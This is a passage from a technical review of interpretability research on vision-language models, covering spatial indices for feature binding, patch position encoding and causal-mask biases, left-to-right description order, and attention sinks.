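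Model size doesn't explain the split. InternVL3.5 reaches 64.0% with 2 billion parameters, while LLaVA-1.5 stays at about 39% with either 7 or 13 billion. The most suggestive comparison is between Bunny and Ovis, which both use the SigLIP-so400m encoder. Redirection reaches 8.3% in Bunny, whose developers froze the encoder, and 68.7% in Ovis, whose developers trained it further.

However, Bunny and Ovis differ in much more than this. Bunny is smaller and has a different language model, and Ovis converts image patches into tokens using a learned visual vocabulary. Bunny's low score also shows only that the intervention didn't work, not whether Bunny has heads that follow the question. With 50 heads redirected, only 4.7% of its answers were incoherent, but just 1.7% described the chosen panel. If Bunny had coherently described panels at random, about one in six answers would have been right.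 Most of its answers were therefore probably refusals or nearly the same as without redirection, both of which count as misses.

Image resolution could also contribute. LLaVA, Ovis and InternVL normally crop an image to a square, which would have removed most of each strip, so Gandikota and Bau squashed the strips into squares. This narrowed a 256-pixel-wide panel to 56 pixels in LLaVA, 64 in Ovis and about 75 in InternVL. Ovis handled panels nearly as narrow as LLaVA's, so the squashing can't be the whole explanation.

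LLaVA-NeXT may not belong with the frozen models. LLaVA (2024), a report by its developers on their training choices, describes a baseline with the same kind of encoder and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The second stage of training updates the full model, with a separate learning rate for the encoder. If the developers also trained the version in the table this way, it is a counterexample, because its encoder was trained and it still scored only 35.3%.

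The biggest problem for the hypothesis is that LLaVA's localization heads reliably find described objects, which they couldn't do if the image tokens were too vague for a head to tell objects apart. Park and colleagues also found heads that a LLaVA-NeXT model needs to locate objects. LLaVA may well have heads that attend to the right object, but redirecting them has less influence on what it writes. Gandikota and Bau call their explanation a hypothesis and say that testing it would require training the same encoder and language model twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable.

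## Using an object's place in the image as an index

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A model that registered only those colours and shapes couldn't tell the two pictures apart and would have to guess which shape was red. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Localization heads, visual retrieval heads and gaze heads all attend to the region that a description picks out, but finding them didn't explain how a model keeps one object's features separate from another's.

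Qwen2.5-VL-7B reuses its code for "red" across shapes, so it needs some other way to record which shape the red belongs to. It would not need one if it had an unrelated code for every combination, so that "red square" had nothing in common with "red circle". Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested which kind of code the model uses by showing it single coloured letters. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar vectors. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared features, and at 0.63 with the one expected from unrelated codes.

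Language models use binding IDs as indices in text. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models instead use an object's place in the image, an index the paper calls a position ID. Whatever is on the left gets the same ID, whether it is a square or a mug.

### One prompt, three groups of heads

The main task is to complete a caption. Suppose the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "In this image there is a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue circle". The table shows the proposed stages and the corresponding layers in Qwen2-VL-7B.

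| Heads | Layers | Active at | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | 12–16 | "red square" in the prompt | the place of the red square (left) |
| ID selection | 18–19 | the last token | the place of the object still to be described (right) |
| Feature retrieval | 20–27 | the last token | the features at that place (blue, circle) |

For the question "Which shape is red?", the described object is also the target, so the second stage would only have to pass the index along.

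In the first version of the paper, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) measured where the five highest-scoring heads in each of the two later groups attend. The feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the patches of the target, the object the model was about to describe, while the ID selection heads attended mainly to the words for the previous object. A search for heads that attend to the target's patches would therefore miss the ID selection heads, even though they determine which patches the feature retrieval heads attend to.

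The groups have no fixed size. Assouel and colleagues score every head for each stage and use as many of the top-scoring heads as an experiment needs, usually between 20 and 250.

### Separating the stages

The first evidence comes from comparing the model's vectors across many images. For every pair of images, the researchers measured how similar the vectors at a given token were. They then checked whether these similarities followed the objects' places or their features. For example, if the missing object is a red square in the top left corner of one image and a red circle in the bottom right corner of another, the pair has a place similarity of 0 and a feature similarity of 0.5, because only the colours match.

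In Qwen2-VL, the vectors at the words describing an object tracked the object's place in the image most closely in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, the vectors tracked the target's place in layers 18 to 21 and its features in layers 23 to 26. This order is consistent with the three stages, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

To find the heads, Assouel and colleagues used activation patching on images with two objects, copying one head's output at a time from a run on a second image with the same prompt.

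| Heads sought | Second image | Output copied at | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | square and circle trade places | "red square" | "red" |
| ID selection | square and circle trade places | the last token | "red" |
| Feature retrieval | the circle is green | the last token | "green" |

Swapping the objects' places distinguishes a head that carries an object's place from one that carries its features. The missing object is still the blue circle in the swapped image, so a head that carries its colour would leave the answer unchanged. A head that carries its place would now carry "left", which is where the red square is in the first image. The ID retrieval test works one step earlier. The copied output marks the right-hand place as already described, so the later heads select the left-hand one.

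A head's score is the change in the gap between two logits:

$$s = (z'_{\text{predicted}} - z'_{\text{original}}) - (z_{\text{predicted}} - z_{\text{original}})$$

Here $z$ is the logit before patching and $z'$ is the logit after. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest scores are about 0.2 for ID retrieval heads, 0.5 for ID selection heads and 2 for feature retrieval heads. These correspond to multiplying the odds of the predicted answer over the original one by about 1.2, 1.6 and 7. A single ID retrieval head therefore has very little effect, so the evidence for that stage depends on the combined effect of many such heads.

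Assouel and colleagues ran these tests on seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families and report the same order of stages in all of them. A 2026 blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, finds the same trend in most models, but in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision the groups overlap across layers. The reproduction is a weak test of the patching scores because it used only one sample per condition, compared with 50 in the paper.

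### Editing an index

If heads pass on an index, changing it should change the answer in a predictable way. Assouel and colleagues estimated the index for "left" by averaging a head's output over many images in which the target was on the left, and did the same for "right". They then edited the output of each chosen head:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \alpha\,(d_{\text{left}} - d_{\text{right}})$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The test images were computer-rendered scenes of two coloured animals on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum. If the prompt mentioned the red dolphin on the left, the edit should make the model describe the red dolphin again instead of the other animal. For the feature retrieval heads, the researchers edited the queries because, according to the theory, these heads use the index to search the image.

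The edit worked in more than 79% of cases for every group of heads in every model. This is strong evidence for an index that doesn't depend on what the object is, although the figure is for the best of many combinations of $\alpha$ and number of heads that the researchers tried. Results were similar in the reproduction, except for the ID retrieval heads in LLaVA models.

For the queries to match the keys of the image tokens, those keys should contain the index too. In the first version of the paper, the researchers showed Qwen2-VL-7B four shapes in a 2 × 2 grid and asked for the colour of one of them. When they swapped the index part of two objects' keys from layer 21 onwards, without moving the objects, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. Swapping it only in earlier layers was far less effective, as expected if the feature retrieval heads use these keys.

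The 2026 version reports that a similar edit was highly effective in six models. The reproduction could not confirm this, even after its author changed a prompt that LLaVA models treated as already complete. The author suspects the result depends heavily on the prompt and on details such as which tokens count as part of an object.

An index could represent an object's fixed position in the image or its position relative to the other objects. To test this, Assouel and colleagues put a 2 × 2 group of objects in different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so that the object in the centre of the image was sometimes the top left member of the group and sometimes the bottom right one. In Qwen models, the index mostly depended on the object's position within the group. The result was less clear in the LLaVA models.

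*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an informal proof that spatial IDs arise in any vision-language model that uses position encoding. Assouel and colleagues accept that the index may be related to position encoding, but point out that position encoding alone doesn't group the patches of one object or perform the functions of the three sets of heads. An index that changes when the other objects in the group move also seems to need more than a fixed label for each patch.

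### Scenes whose objects share features

The first stage should be harder when objects share features. In a scene with a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, the words "red square" match one object fully and two others in only colour or shape. Assouel and colleagues compared such scenes with scenes in which every object had its own colour and shape. When objects shared features, the model's vectors corresponded less closely to the objects' places, both at the words of the prompt and at the last token, and accuracy was lower.

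They then tried to repair the errors. They averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads for each place in the grid, using successful runs on scenes with distinct features, and inserted the average for the target's place into runs on scenes with shared features. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the reproduction's results for grids of nine objects.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared, index inserted | Reproduction: shared | Reproduction: index inserted |
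|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 44.5 | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 70.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 95.5 | 99.0 |

Every model improves in the original experiment, so bad indices cause some of the errors. But inserting an index that points to the right object closes only 11% to 50% of the gap between the two kinds of scene. The rest of the gap could come from the feature retrieval stage or from imprecision in the inserted index, which is how Assouel and colleagues explain the small gain in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They write in their abstract that binding errors "can be traced directly to failures in these mechanisms", which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify.

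In the reproduction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 95.5% of the scenes with shared features right before any intervention on its heads, compared with 51.2% in the paper. The choice of heads therefore can't explain the difference. The prompts or images probably differed in some way, so it is unclear how common these errors are in Qwen models.

Haputhanthri and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, found competition between similar objects in a harder task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to find a target, such as a green T, among other coloured letters. Its attention to the other letters went mainly to those that shared the target's colour or shape. They then trained the model to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. After this training, the model attended more to the target and much less to the other letters.

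Training models to point also helped them count. Models trained on at most 10 objects could count 11 to 15 if they had learned to point, while models trained to answer directly fell to 0% accuracy on these larger numbers. A model that goes through the objects one at a time has to keep only one object's features together at each step.

The index heads also appear to matter for counting. When Assouel and colleagues set the outputs of the 250 highest-scoring heads of Qwen2.5-VL-32B to zero, its counting accuracy fell to 0%, but it stayed near 70% when they did the same to the 500 lowest-scoring heads. Random heads would have been a fairer control, since the lowest-scoring heads may do little in any task. The reproduction found almost no difference between removing high-scoring and low-scoring heads.

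### Two mugs that differ only in place

Suppose a shelf holds two identical mugs, and the prompt refers to "the mug on the left". Assouel and colleagues describe a first stage that finds an index by matching features, but "mug" matches both objects, so it can't supply a single index. Only "left" distinguishes them, and it describes the index itself rather than the mug's appearance.

Assouel and colleagues asked questions such as "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" a named object, but they didn't test identical objects. Adding the right object's index, estimated from the caption task, to the outputs of 100 ID selection heads improved the answers in five models. This suggests that the models use the same indices in both tasks. It doesn't show how the models use the word "left" to find the right index, because the researchers supplied it.

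Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied a case closer to that of the mugs. Their images show three squares of equal size in a row, for example red, green and blue, and the model has to complete "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The word "square" doesn't distinguish the red one from the blue one.

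Cui and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from a run with different colours and the opposite direction, in which the right answer was a black square in third place. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed "red" when they copied the vector in layers 0 to 19. It became "blue", the colour in third place in the original picture, in layers 20 to 22, and "black" from layer 23. So the model first selects a place and then retrieves the colour, as Assouel and colleagues describe. Cui and colleagues found the same sequence in all five of their models.

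However, the green square gives the model a starting point it can find by colour. "The mug on the left" has no such reference object, so the model must compare the mugs with each other. An index relative to the group would suit this comparison, though LLaVA's error with the third banana from the right may mean that the index becomes imprecise in a row of identical objects.

### Where the index is stored

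Assouel and colleagues locate the index in the image tokens of the object's patches, but Cui and colleagues disagree. Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens of the left square with those of a square of the same colour on the right of another picture, and did the reverse for the right square. This did not reliably change the model's answer. When they also replaced the background tokens in a strip around each square, the answer switched to the square on the other side.

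Making the replacement before the first layer of Qwen2-VL-7B's language model still caused the switch, so the information came from the vision encoder. A simple classifier trained to recognise left, middle and right from the squares' tokens also sorted the empty background into matching strips.

To see what the language model could do alone, they removed information about the squares' order from the encoder's output but kept the colours. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60%, where guessing would give 33%. Replacing only the squares' tokens now changed the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model can evidently build an index on the objects' tokens, but it normally relies more on the layout that the encoder provides. Pixtral-12B is an exception, because it seems to build the index mostly in the language model. It got only 55% of these questions right.

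The two results on object tokens may be compatible. Assouel and colleagues edited keys in many late layers at once, while Cui and colleagues replaced whole vectors one layer at a time, so later layers could restore the original order from the background. The experiments also used different questions, with one set naming the target's shape and the other giving its direction from another square.

### Photographs

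Both groups tested models on photographs from COCO. Assouel and colleagues could not tell which index a model gives to each object in a photograph, so they assumed that it lists objects in index order. They averaged the outputs of the ID selection heads just before the first item across many lists. When the model listed the objects in other photographs, they inserted this average just before the second item and predicted that the model would repeat the first.

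They report that this worked in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 models, while the reproduction found a weaker effect in LLaVA. But the first object on a list can be anywhere in a photograph, so an average over many photographs can't represent one place. The inserted vector may instead encode "the object that comes first", which would make it more like the ordering IDs in text than a spatial index.

Cui and colleagues tested place more directly by asking, for example, whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They took the directions their classifiers had learned for each place and added all of them to every image token, to strengthen whatever layout information was there. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% when they added random directions. These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers used the edit strength that worked best for each photograph.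 When they instead used other photographs to choose one strength for each type of question, the edit corrected 18 of 52 errors and random directions corrected 9.

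## How the order of image patches affects where heads look

Cui and colleagues found that most information about the layout of a picture comes from the vision encoder. The language model also gives each image token a position in the sequence. In a 4 × 4 grid of patches in raster order, the top row has positions 0 to 3, the second row 4 to 7, the third row 8 to 11 and the bottom row 12 to 15. Patch 5, the second patch in the second row, is one step from the patch on its right (6) but four steps from the patch below it (9).

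One-dimensional RoPE depends only on these steps. Suppose a pair of entries rotates by 0.1 radians per position, and the query and key have length 1 and match before rotation. Their score is 0.995 for the patch on the right, an almost perfect match, and 0.92 for the patch below. In LLaVA-1.5, the patch below is 24 steps away, which lowers its score to −0.74 and makes it a bad match.

The Qwen-VL models, from Qwen2-VL onwards, use multimodal RoPE (M-RoPE) instead. Each image token gets a row number and a column number, plus a time number for video, and different pairs of entries rotate by different numbers. Leaving out time, the score from one row pair and one column pair is

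$$q_r^\top R(\Delta r\,\theta_1)\,k_r + q_c^\top R(\Delta c\,\theta_2)\,k_c$$

where $\Delta r$ and $\Delta c$ are the differences in row and column. A text token has the same value for all its numbers, and text after an image continues from the image's largest number. In the 4 × 4 example, the first token of the question therefore counts as row 4, column 4.

| From | To | Steps in raster order | Rows and columns apart |
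|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 5 | Patch 6, on its right | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Patch 5 | Patch 9, below it | 4 | 1 and 0 |
| Patch 3 | Patch 4, in the next row | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| First question token | Patch 15, bottom right | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| First question token | Patch 0, top left | 16 | 4 and 4 |

In *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) argue that flattening an image discards structure that spatial reasoning needs. They report that two-dimensional position encodings and differently trained image encoders can improve results on several spatial benchmarks.

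However, M-RoPE doesn't change the causal mask, so patch 5 still can't attend to patch 9, although patch 9 can attend to patch 5.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

If a model answers questions about the bottom right of a picture better than questions about the top left, position encoding and the causal mask are both possible reasons, because in raster order both favour the bottom right. The patches there are closest to the question. They also come last, and the causal mask lets patch 15 attend to every other patch but patch 0 only to itself, so later patches can contain information about more of the picture.

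A model can also learn biases from its training data. If most captions start with whatever is on the left, the model will probably do the same, regardless of its position encoding or mask.

### Renumbering the patches

The claim that RoPE puts the top of a picture at a disadvantage goes back to Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*. They trained one version of LLaVA with raster order and another with the reverse order, which puts the top left patch closest to the question. They then cut objects out of photographs, pasted them at 144 places on a template, and asked both models whether the object was there. These are the numbers of correct answers in the corners:

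| Corner | Raster order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1,013 | 1,226 |
| Top right | 1,153 | 1,283 |
| Bottom left | 1,196 | 1,135 |
| Bottom right | 1,154 | 1,091 |

Reversing the patch order helped in both top corners and hurt in both bottom corners, so order matters. But distance from the question explains only part of the pattern. With raster order, the bottom right corner is closest to the question, yet the model got only 1,154 answers right there, compared with up to 1,563 in the third row from the bottom.

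The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding either. Xing and colleagues describe the change as reversing the sequence order of the image tokens, which would also reverse the causal mask. They also compared attention with and without RoPE, which is a more specific test of position encoding. With RoPE, the question's tokens attended less to the patches at the start of the sequence.

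Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-LLaVA*, found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5. Across 3,000 test questions, attention from the question to the image was dense at the lower right and sparse elsewhere.

Both teams responded by renumbering the patches. Xing and colleagues count from zero in concentric squares from the edge to the centre (below left). Zhao and colleagues start from zero in all four corners and add up the steps along rows and columns (below right).

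$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid, the concentric version uses 12 position numbers instead of 576, so no patch is far from the question. Both teams changed the causal mask to match, so their results again don't separate the two causes.

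The main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. With concentric numbering, accuracy on COCO photographs rose from 81.4% to 86.9%. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 6.7 points with their numbering. Some of these gains may come from a weak baseline. Xing and colleagues took their baseline scores from another paper. In *Beyond Semantics*, by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 87.3 on POPE, though perhaps on a different selection of questions. Renumbering also affects every head at once, so a better score doesn't show which heads depend on distance.

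### The same picture in nine places

Later results don't fit the idea that attention simply fades with distance. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, put a picture in a 3 × 3 collage with eight others and asked whether any of them matched a caption. They did this with 10,000 pictures and moved each one through all nine places. Averaging their accuracy figures over each row gives these percentages:

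| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| Gemma3n-E4B | 90.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9 | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.3 |

Three of the models are clearly best in the top row, which is farthest from the question. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B does better towards the bottom. Changing the resolution, and so the number of image tokens, made little difference to the pattern. The right answer was always "yes", so a tendency to answer "yes" would raise a model's score, but it shouldn't by itself favour one row over another.

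Zhu and colleagues suggest that M-RoPE, which numbers image patches by row and column, makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B more consistent. But Qwen3-VL-8B uses a newer version of M-RoPE and is more biased, so this numbering doesn't guarantee that a model treats all positions in an image equally.

The encoder doesn't seem to be responsible. When Zhu and colleagues pasted a picture at nine places on a white background, the similarity between the image tokens and the caption hardly changed. They suspect the causal mask, because it prevents early patches from using information from later ones. Mixing information about the whole image into every image token reduced the variance in accuracy across the nine places from 14.9 to 8.1 in LLaVA and from 6.0 to 3.5 in Qwen3-VL-8B. This fits their hypothesis, but they didn't change the mask itself, and the extra context could have helped for other reasons.

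*Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides a more direct test for inputs with several images. It compares the usual mask, which lets later images attend to earlier ones, with one that blocks all attention between images and one that allows it in both directions. Both alternatives made accuracy much more even across positions. This isolates the effect of the mask only between images, and the patches of a single image might behave differently.

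### Shuffling the image tokens

Qi and colleagues tested how much the order matters at all. They took the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B after the encoder and projector, and put them in random order before the language model processed them. Each token kept its content but got a random position. The scores, in per cent, hardly fell:

| Benchmark | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
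| POPE | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| GQA | 61.4 | 58.6 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 56.3 |

This is like the swap test for text heads, except that it measures the model's answers instead of each head's attention. If heads had to find the mug by its place in the sequence, shuffling the patches would make those answers much worse. The heads that matter for these benchmarks evidently find most of the relevant patches by their content.

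Qi and colleagues conclude that the model treats an image as a "bag of tokens", but it could still have information about layout. The encoder had already processed the patches in their proper places, so each token's vector could indicate where its patch came from.

The benchmarks are also too easy to test layout properly. Qi and colleagues retrained the model with fewer image tokens, down to a single token for the whole picture, which makes it impossible for any head to attend to one part of the picture rather than another. Even then, accuracy on three of the benchmarks fell by at most 8.5 points.

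They therefore made a harder test with pictures of two to six coloured shapes. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 scored 71% to 80% on questions about a place in the picture, such as which colour is at the bottom, but only 34% to 39% on questions about one shape's position relative to another.

Their explanation is that image tokens have vectors typically 10 to 100 times longer than those of text tokens, which drowns out the effect of RoPE. The effect can't be that direct, because LLaVA's language model rescales every token's vector before computing queries and keys. Still, shortening the image vectors and retraining raised the score on the shapes from 56.6% to 59.3%. Adding features from earlier encoder layers raised it to 64.8%. Most of the gain thus came from better layout information in the tokens' content, which doesn't depend on the language model's position encoding.

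### Describing the left side first

Many models describe a picture from left to right. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025) joined 50 pairs of pictures side by side, made a second version of each with the two pictures swapped, and prompted each model with "Describe the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97% of the 100 images, as did AIN, a model tuned for Arabic, which is read from right to left.

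Chaudhary and colleagues take the result for AIN as evidence against reading direction as the main cause. The evidence is weak because AIN was tuned from an existing model and tuning may not remove an earlier bias, as they acknowledge. They also found no left-first rule in the annotator instructions for two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome. But annotators may start on the left without being told to, and the researchers didn't count how often this happens.

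Chaudhary and colleagues instead suspect the architecture, either the position encoding or the way the encoder handles patches. To support the idea that position embeddings are responsible, they cite an earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' study, but the later version points to the causal mask.

Raster order alone seems an unlikely cause. In the 4 × 4 grid, patches in the left half have an average position of 6.5 in the sequence and those in the right half 8.5, while the top half averages 3.5 and the bottom half 11.5. If sequence order caused the preference, it should be much stronger for top over bottom than for left over right. An easy test would be to stack the same pairs of pictures vertically.

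A model that describes the left side first doesn't necessarily recognise it better. In Zhu and colleagues' collages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 83.3% for pictures in the left column and 82.8% for those in the right column.

Chaudhary and colleagues also asked seven models for descriptions from left to right and from right to left, and compared the lengths of the answers. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average from left to right, and GPT-5 Nano wrote only 3 more. With pairs of screenshots, GPT-5 Nano wrote 180 more characters from right to left. These figures are differences in length between whole answers to two different prompts, so they don't measure how much of each answer was about the left picture.

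### Reading a comic strip in reverse

Gandikota and Bau looked for the part of Qwen3-VL-8B that controls this order. They labeled the panels of a six-panel comic strip with random letters, such as K, T, B, M, R and D. When the prompt asks for the letter on the first panel, the answer is K, but it becomes D if the prompt also tells the model to read the comic in reverse.

They ran the model on 500 pairs of such prompts and took its vectors just before the answer. At each layer $\ell$, the average difference between the two runs gives a "read-in-reverse" direction:

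$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{s=1}^{500}\left(h_{\ell,s}^{\text{reverse}} - h_{\ell,s}^{\text{normal}}\right)$$

Then they gave the model the normal prompt and added $d_\ell$ to its vectors, one layer at a time. In layers 20 to 28, this changed the answer from the first panel's letter to the last panel's. In all other layers it had no effect. At layer 22, the answer switched in 90% of cases with three panels and 97% with six.

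The direction also affects longer answers. When Gandikota and Bau added it in all nine layers while the model narrated a strip, 65% of the narrations began with the last panel. The correlation with the reversed order rose from −0.78 to 0.46. Many of these narrations opened with phrases like "reverse order, from right to left", so the direction may act like an instruction to reverse instead of moving attention directly.

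Six panels have 720 possible orders, and Gandikota and Bau computed a direction for each. Only the direction for full reversal worked well, with 91.3% accuracy, while the others reached about 40%. Yet the model followed all 720 orders perfectly when the prompt stated them explicitly, for example as "4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5".

Reversal suits a fixed direction because the same rule, counting from the other end, applies to every question. Requests for "panel 2" and "panel 4" need different changes, so adding the same vector each time can't work for both. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the model must have a more flexible way to direct attention, and this led them to the gaze heads, whose attention changes with the question.

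The result rules out a strong direction for most whole orders, but each panel could still have its own direction. In layers 20 to 28, the vectors just before the answer formed six clusters, one for each panel in the question, arranged roughly from the first panel to the last. The model may well have an index for "panel 4" in these layers, which the gaze heads then use to attend to the right patches.

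None of these tests changed the order of the patches, their position numbers or the mask, so left-to-right narration in Qwen3-VL-8B is a default that an instruction can override. The tests don't show where the default comes from, although training data is a plausible source. Instructions may be less effective at changing the order in other models. In Chaudhary and colleagues' screenshot test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually began with the left picture even when the prompt asked for right to left.

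### Attention on spatial questions

A model can attend to the wrong place even when a question names the objects. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 questions about pictures, such as where a beer bottle is in relation to an armchair. Image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received about 10% of the attention, averaged over all heads. Raising the attention scores of all image tokens by the same amount didn't improve the answers.

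Where the attention went within the image mattered more. Chen and colleagues used an object detector to draw boxes around the objects, then measured how well each layer's attention matched the boxes. In layer 17, the attention for a randomly chosen correct answer matched the boxes better than the attention for a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. In layer 1, it did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

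They then adjusted how concentrated the attention was based on the model's confidence in its answer. Multiplying the image tokens' scores by a number above 1 sharpens attention, and a number below 1 spreads it out. If two patches have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets about 7 times as much attention as the second. Doubling the scores raises this to about 55 times, and halving them lowers it to about 2.7 times. Accuracy on spatial benchmarks rose by up to 50 points when they sharpened attention for confident answers and spread it out for unconfident ones.

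In the published version, Chen and colleagues report that attention patterns differ substantially between familiar relations such as "on the left side of" and unfamiliar ones such as "in front of". The patch order, position encoding and mask are the same for both, which suggests that the difference comes from the training data. But "in front of" also requires the model to judge depth, which could contribute to the difference. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would need to train the same model twice, for example once on ordinary captions and once on captions that start from the right.

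*Attention in Space* (2026) finds that only a few heads in each of several model families specialise in spatial questions. Removing these heads lowered accuracy and strengthening them raised it, with the patches kept in the same order.

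## One head compared with the average over heads

An average over all heads can hide the few that link a description to its object. Take an invented model with 1,024 heads that is processing "the mug on the left". Three heads give the blue mug 40% of their attention, and the other 1,021 give it 1%. The average is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.40 + 1021 \times 0.01}{1024} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%. Without the three heads it would be 1%, so they hardly show up. Now suppose that every head also gives 5% of its attention to one patch of bare wall. The average map then makes the wall look more than four times as important as the mug. If the mug covers ten patches, each of them gets about 0.11%, and the wall patch is 45 times as bright.

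This only happens because all the heads attend to the same patch of wall. If each head gave its 5% to a different patch, chosen at random from 576, the average for any one patch would be about 0.009%. Averaging removes errors that differ from head to head but keeps errors the heads share. Real models have shared errors in both text and images.

### BERT's separator token

In BERT, the shared target is the separator token, which gets over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. Most of the texts that Clark and colleagues used were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, which would together get about 1.6% of the attention if it were spread evenly. Attention goes more to the token that marks the start of the text in early layers, and to full stops and commas in late layers. An average over BERT's heads therefore mostly shows attention to punctuation and marker tokens.

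More than 90% of the attention from separators goes to separators. This is evidence against a possibility Clark and colleagues considered, that the separator gathers a summary of the text for other heads to use. If it did, heads should attend from the separator to the whole text.

Heads with a known function give a better clue. Head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs, and at words that aren't nouns it attends mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues therefore think that attending to the separator is a way of doing nothing when a head's function doesn't apply. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even in those cases.

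If this is right, averaging over words, like averaging over heads, hides what a head does. Head 8-10's attention is a good indicator of direct objects, but its average attention over all the words in a text would go mostly to the separator token.

### Visual attention sinks

Image tokens can be attention sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also found the localization heads, noticed that a few patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps are bright whether the word is "knife" or "cup", although they show neither. Since their location doesn't depend on the word, the team looked for a cause in the patches' own vectors.

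They found that one or two entries in these vectors are enormous. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they are entries 1415 and 2533. The same two entries are enormous in the token that marks the start of the text, and in LLaMA-2, the language model that LLaVA-1.5 builds on. The sinks in images therefore probably come from a pattern that existed in the language model before it was trained on any images.

This gives a test for sinks that doesn't involve attention. If $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of these entries and $D$ is the number of entries in the vector, a token's score is

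$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} x_i^2}}$$

The score's denominator is the typical size of an entry in the token's vector. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if its score is at least 20. LLaVA-1.5-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries, so a score of 20 means that a single entry accounts for 400/4,096 of the vector's squared length, or about 10%, compared with about 0.02% if all entries were the same size. The huge values appear in layer 2 and last until the final layer.

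To find out whether the model uses these patches, the researchers blocked the text tokens from attending to them. The model's performance barely changed, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random patches. The vectors that heads add to the text tokens were also much shorter for the sinks than for other patches.

Most sinks are in the background, as are most image tokens. In COCO, 93.7% of sink tokens were outside the annotated objects, compared with 90.5% of all image tokens. In Pascal VOC, another image collection, the figures were 90.5% and 82.9%. Most of the random patches in the blocking experiment must therefore have been background too, so being in the background can't be what makes a patch dispensable. The remaining 6% to 10% of sinks are on an object, and one of them could be on the mug.

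Kang and colleagues then took 60% of the attention that a head gave to sinks in the text and the image, and divided it among the other image patches in proportion to the attention they already received. Doing this only in heads that already attended to the image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks.

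So attention on sinks is harmless only as long as it stays there. An inactive head needs a sink, and moving its attention to real patches probably forces it to pass on information it would normally leave out.

### Two findings about average maps

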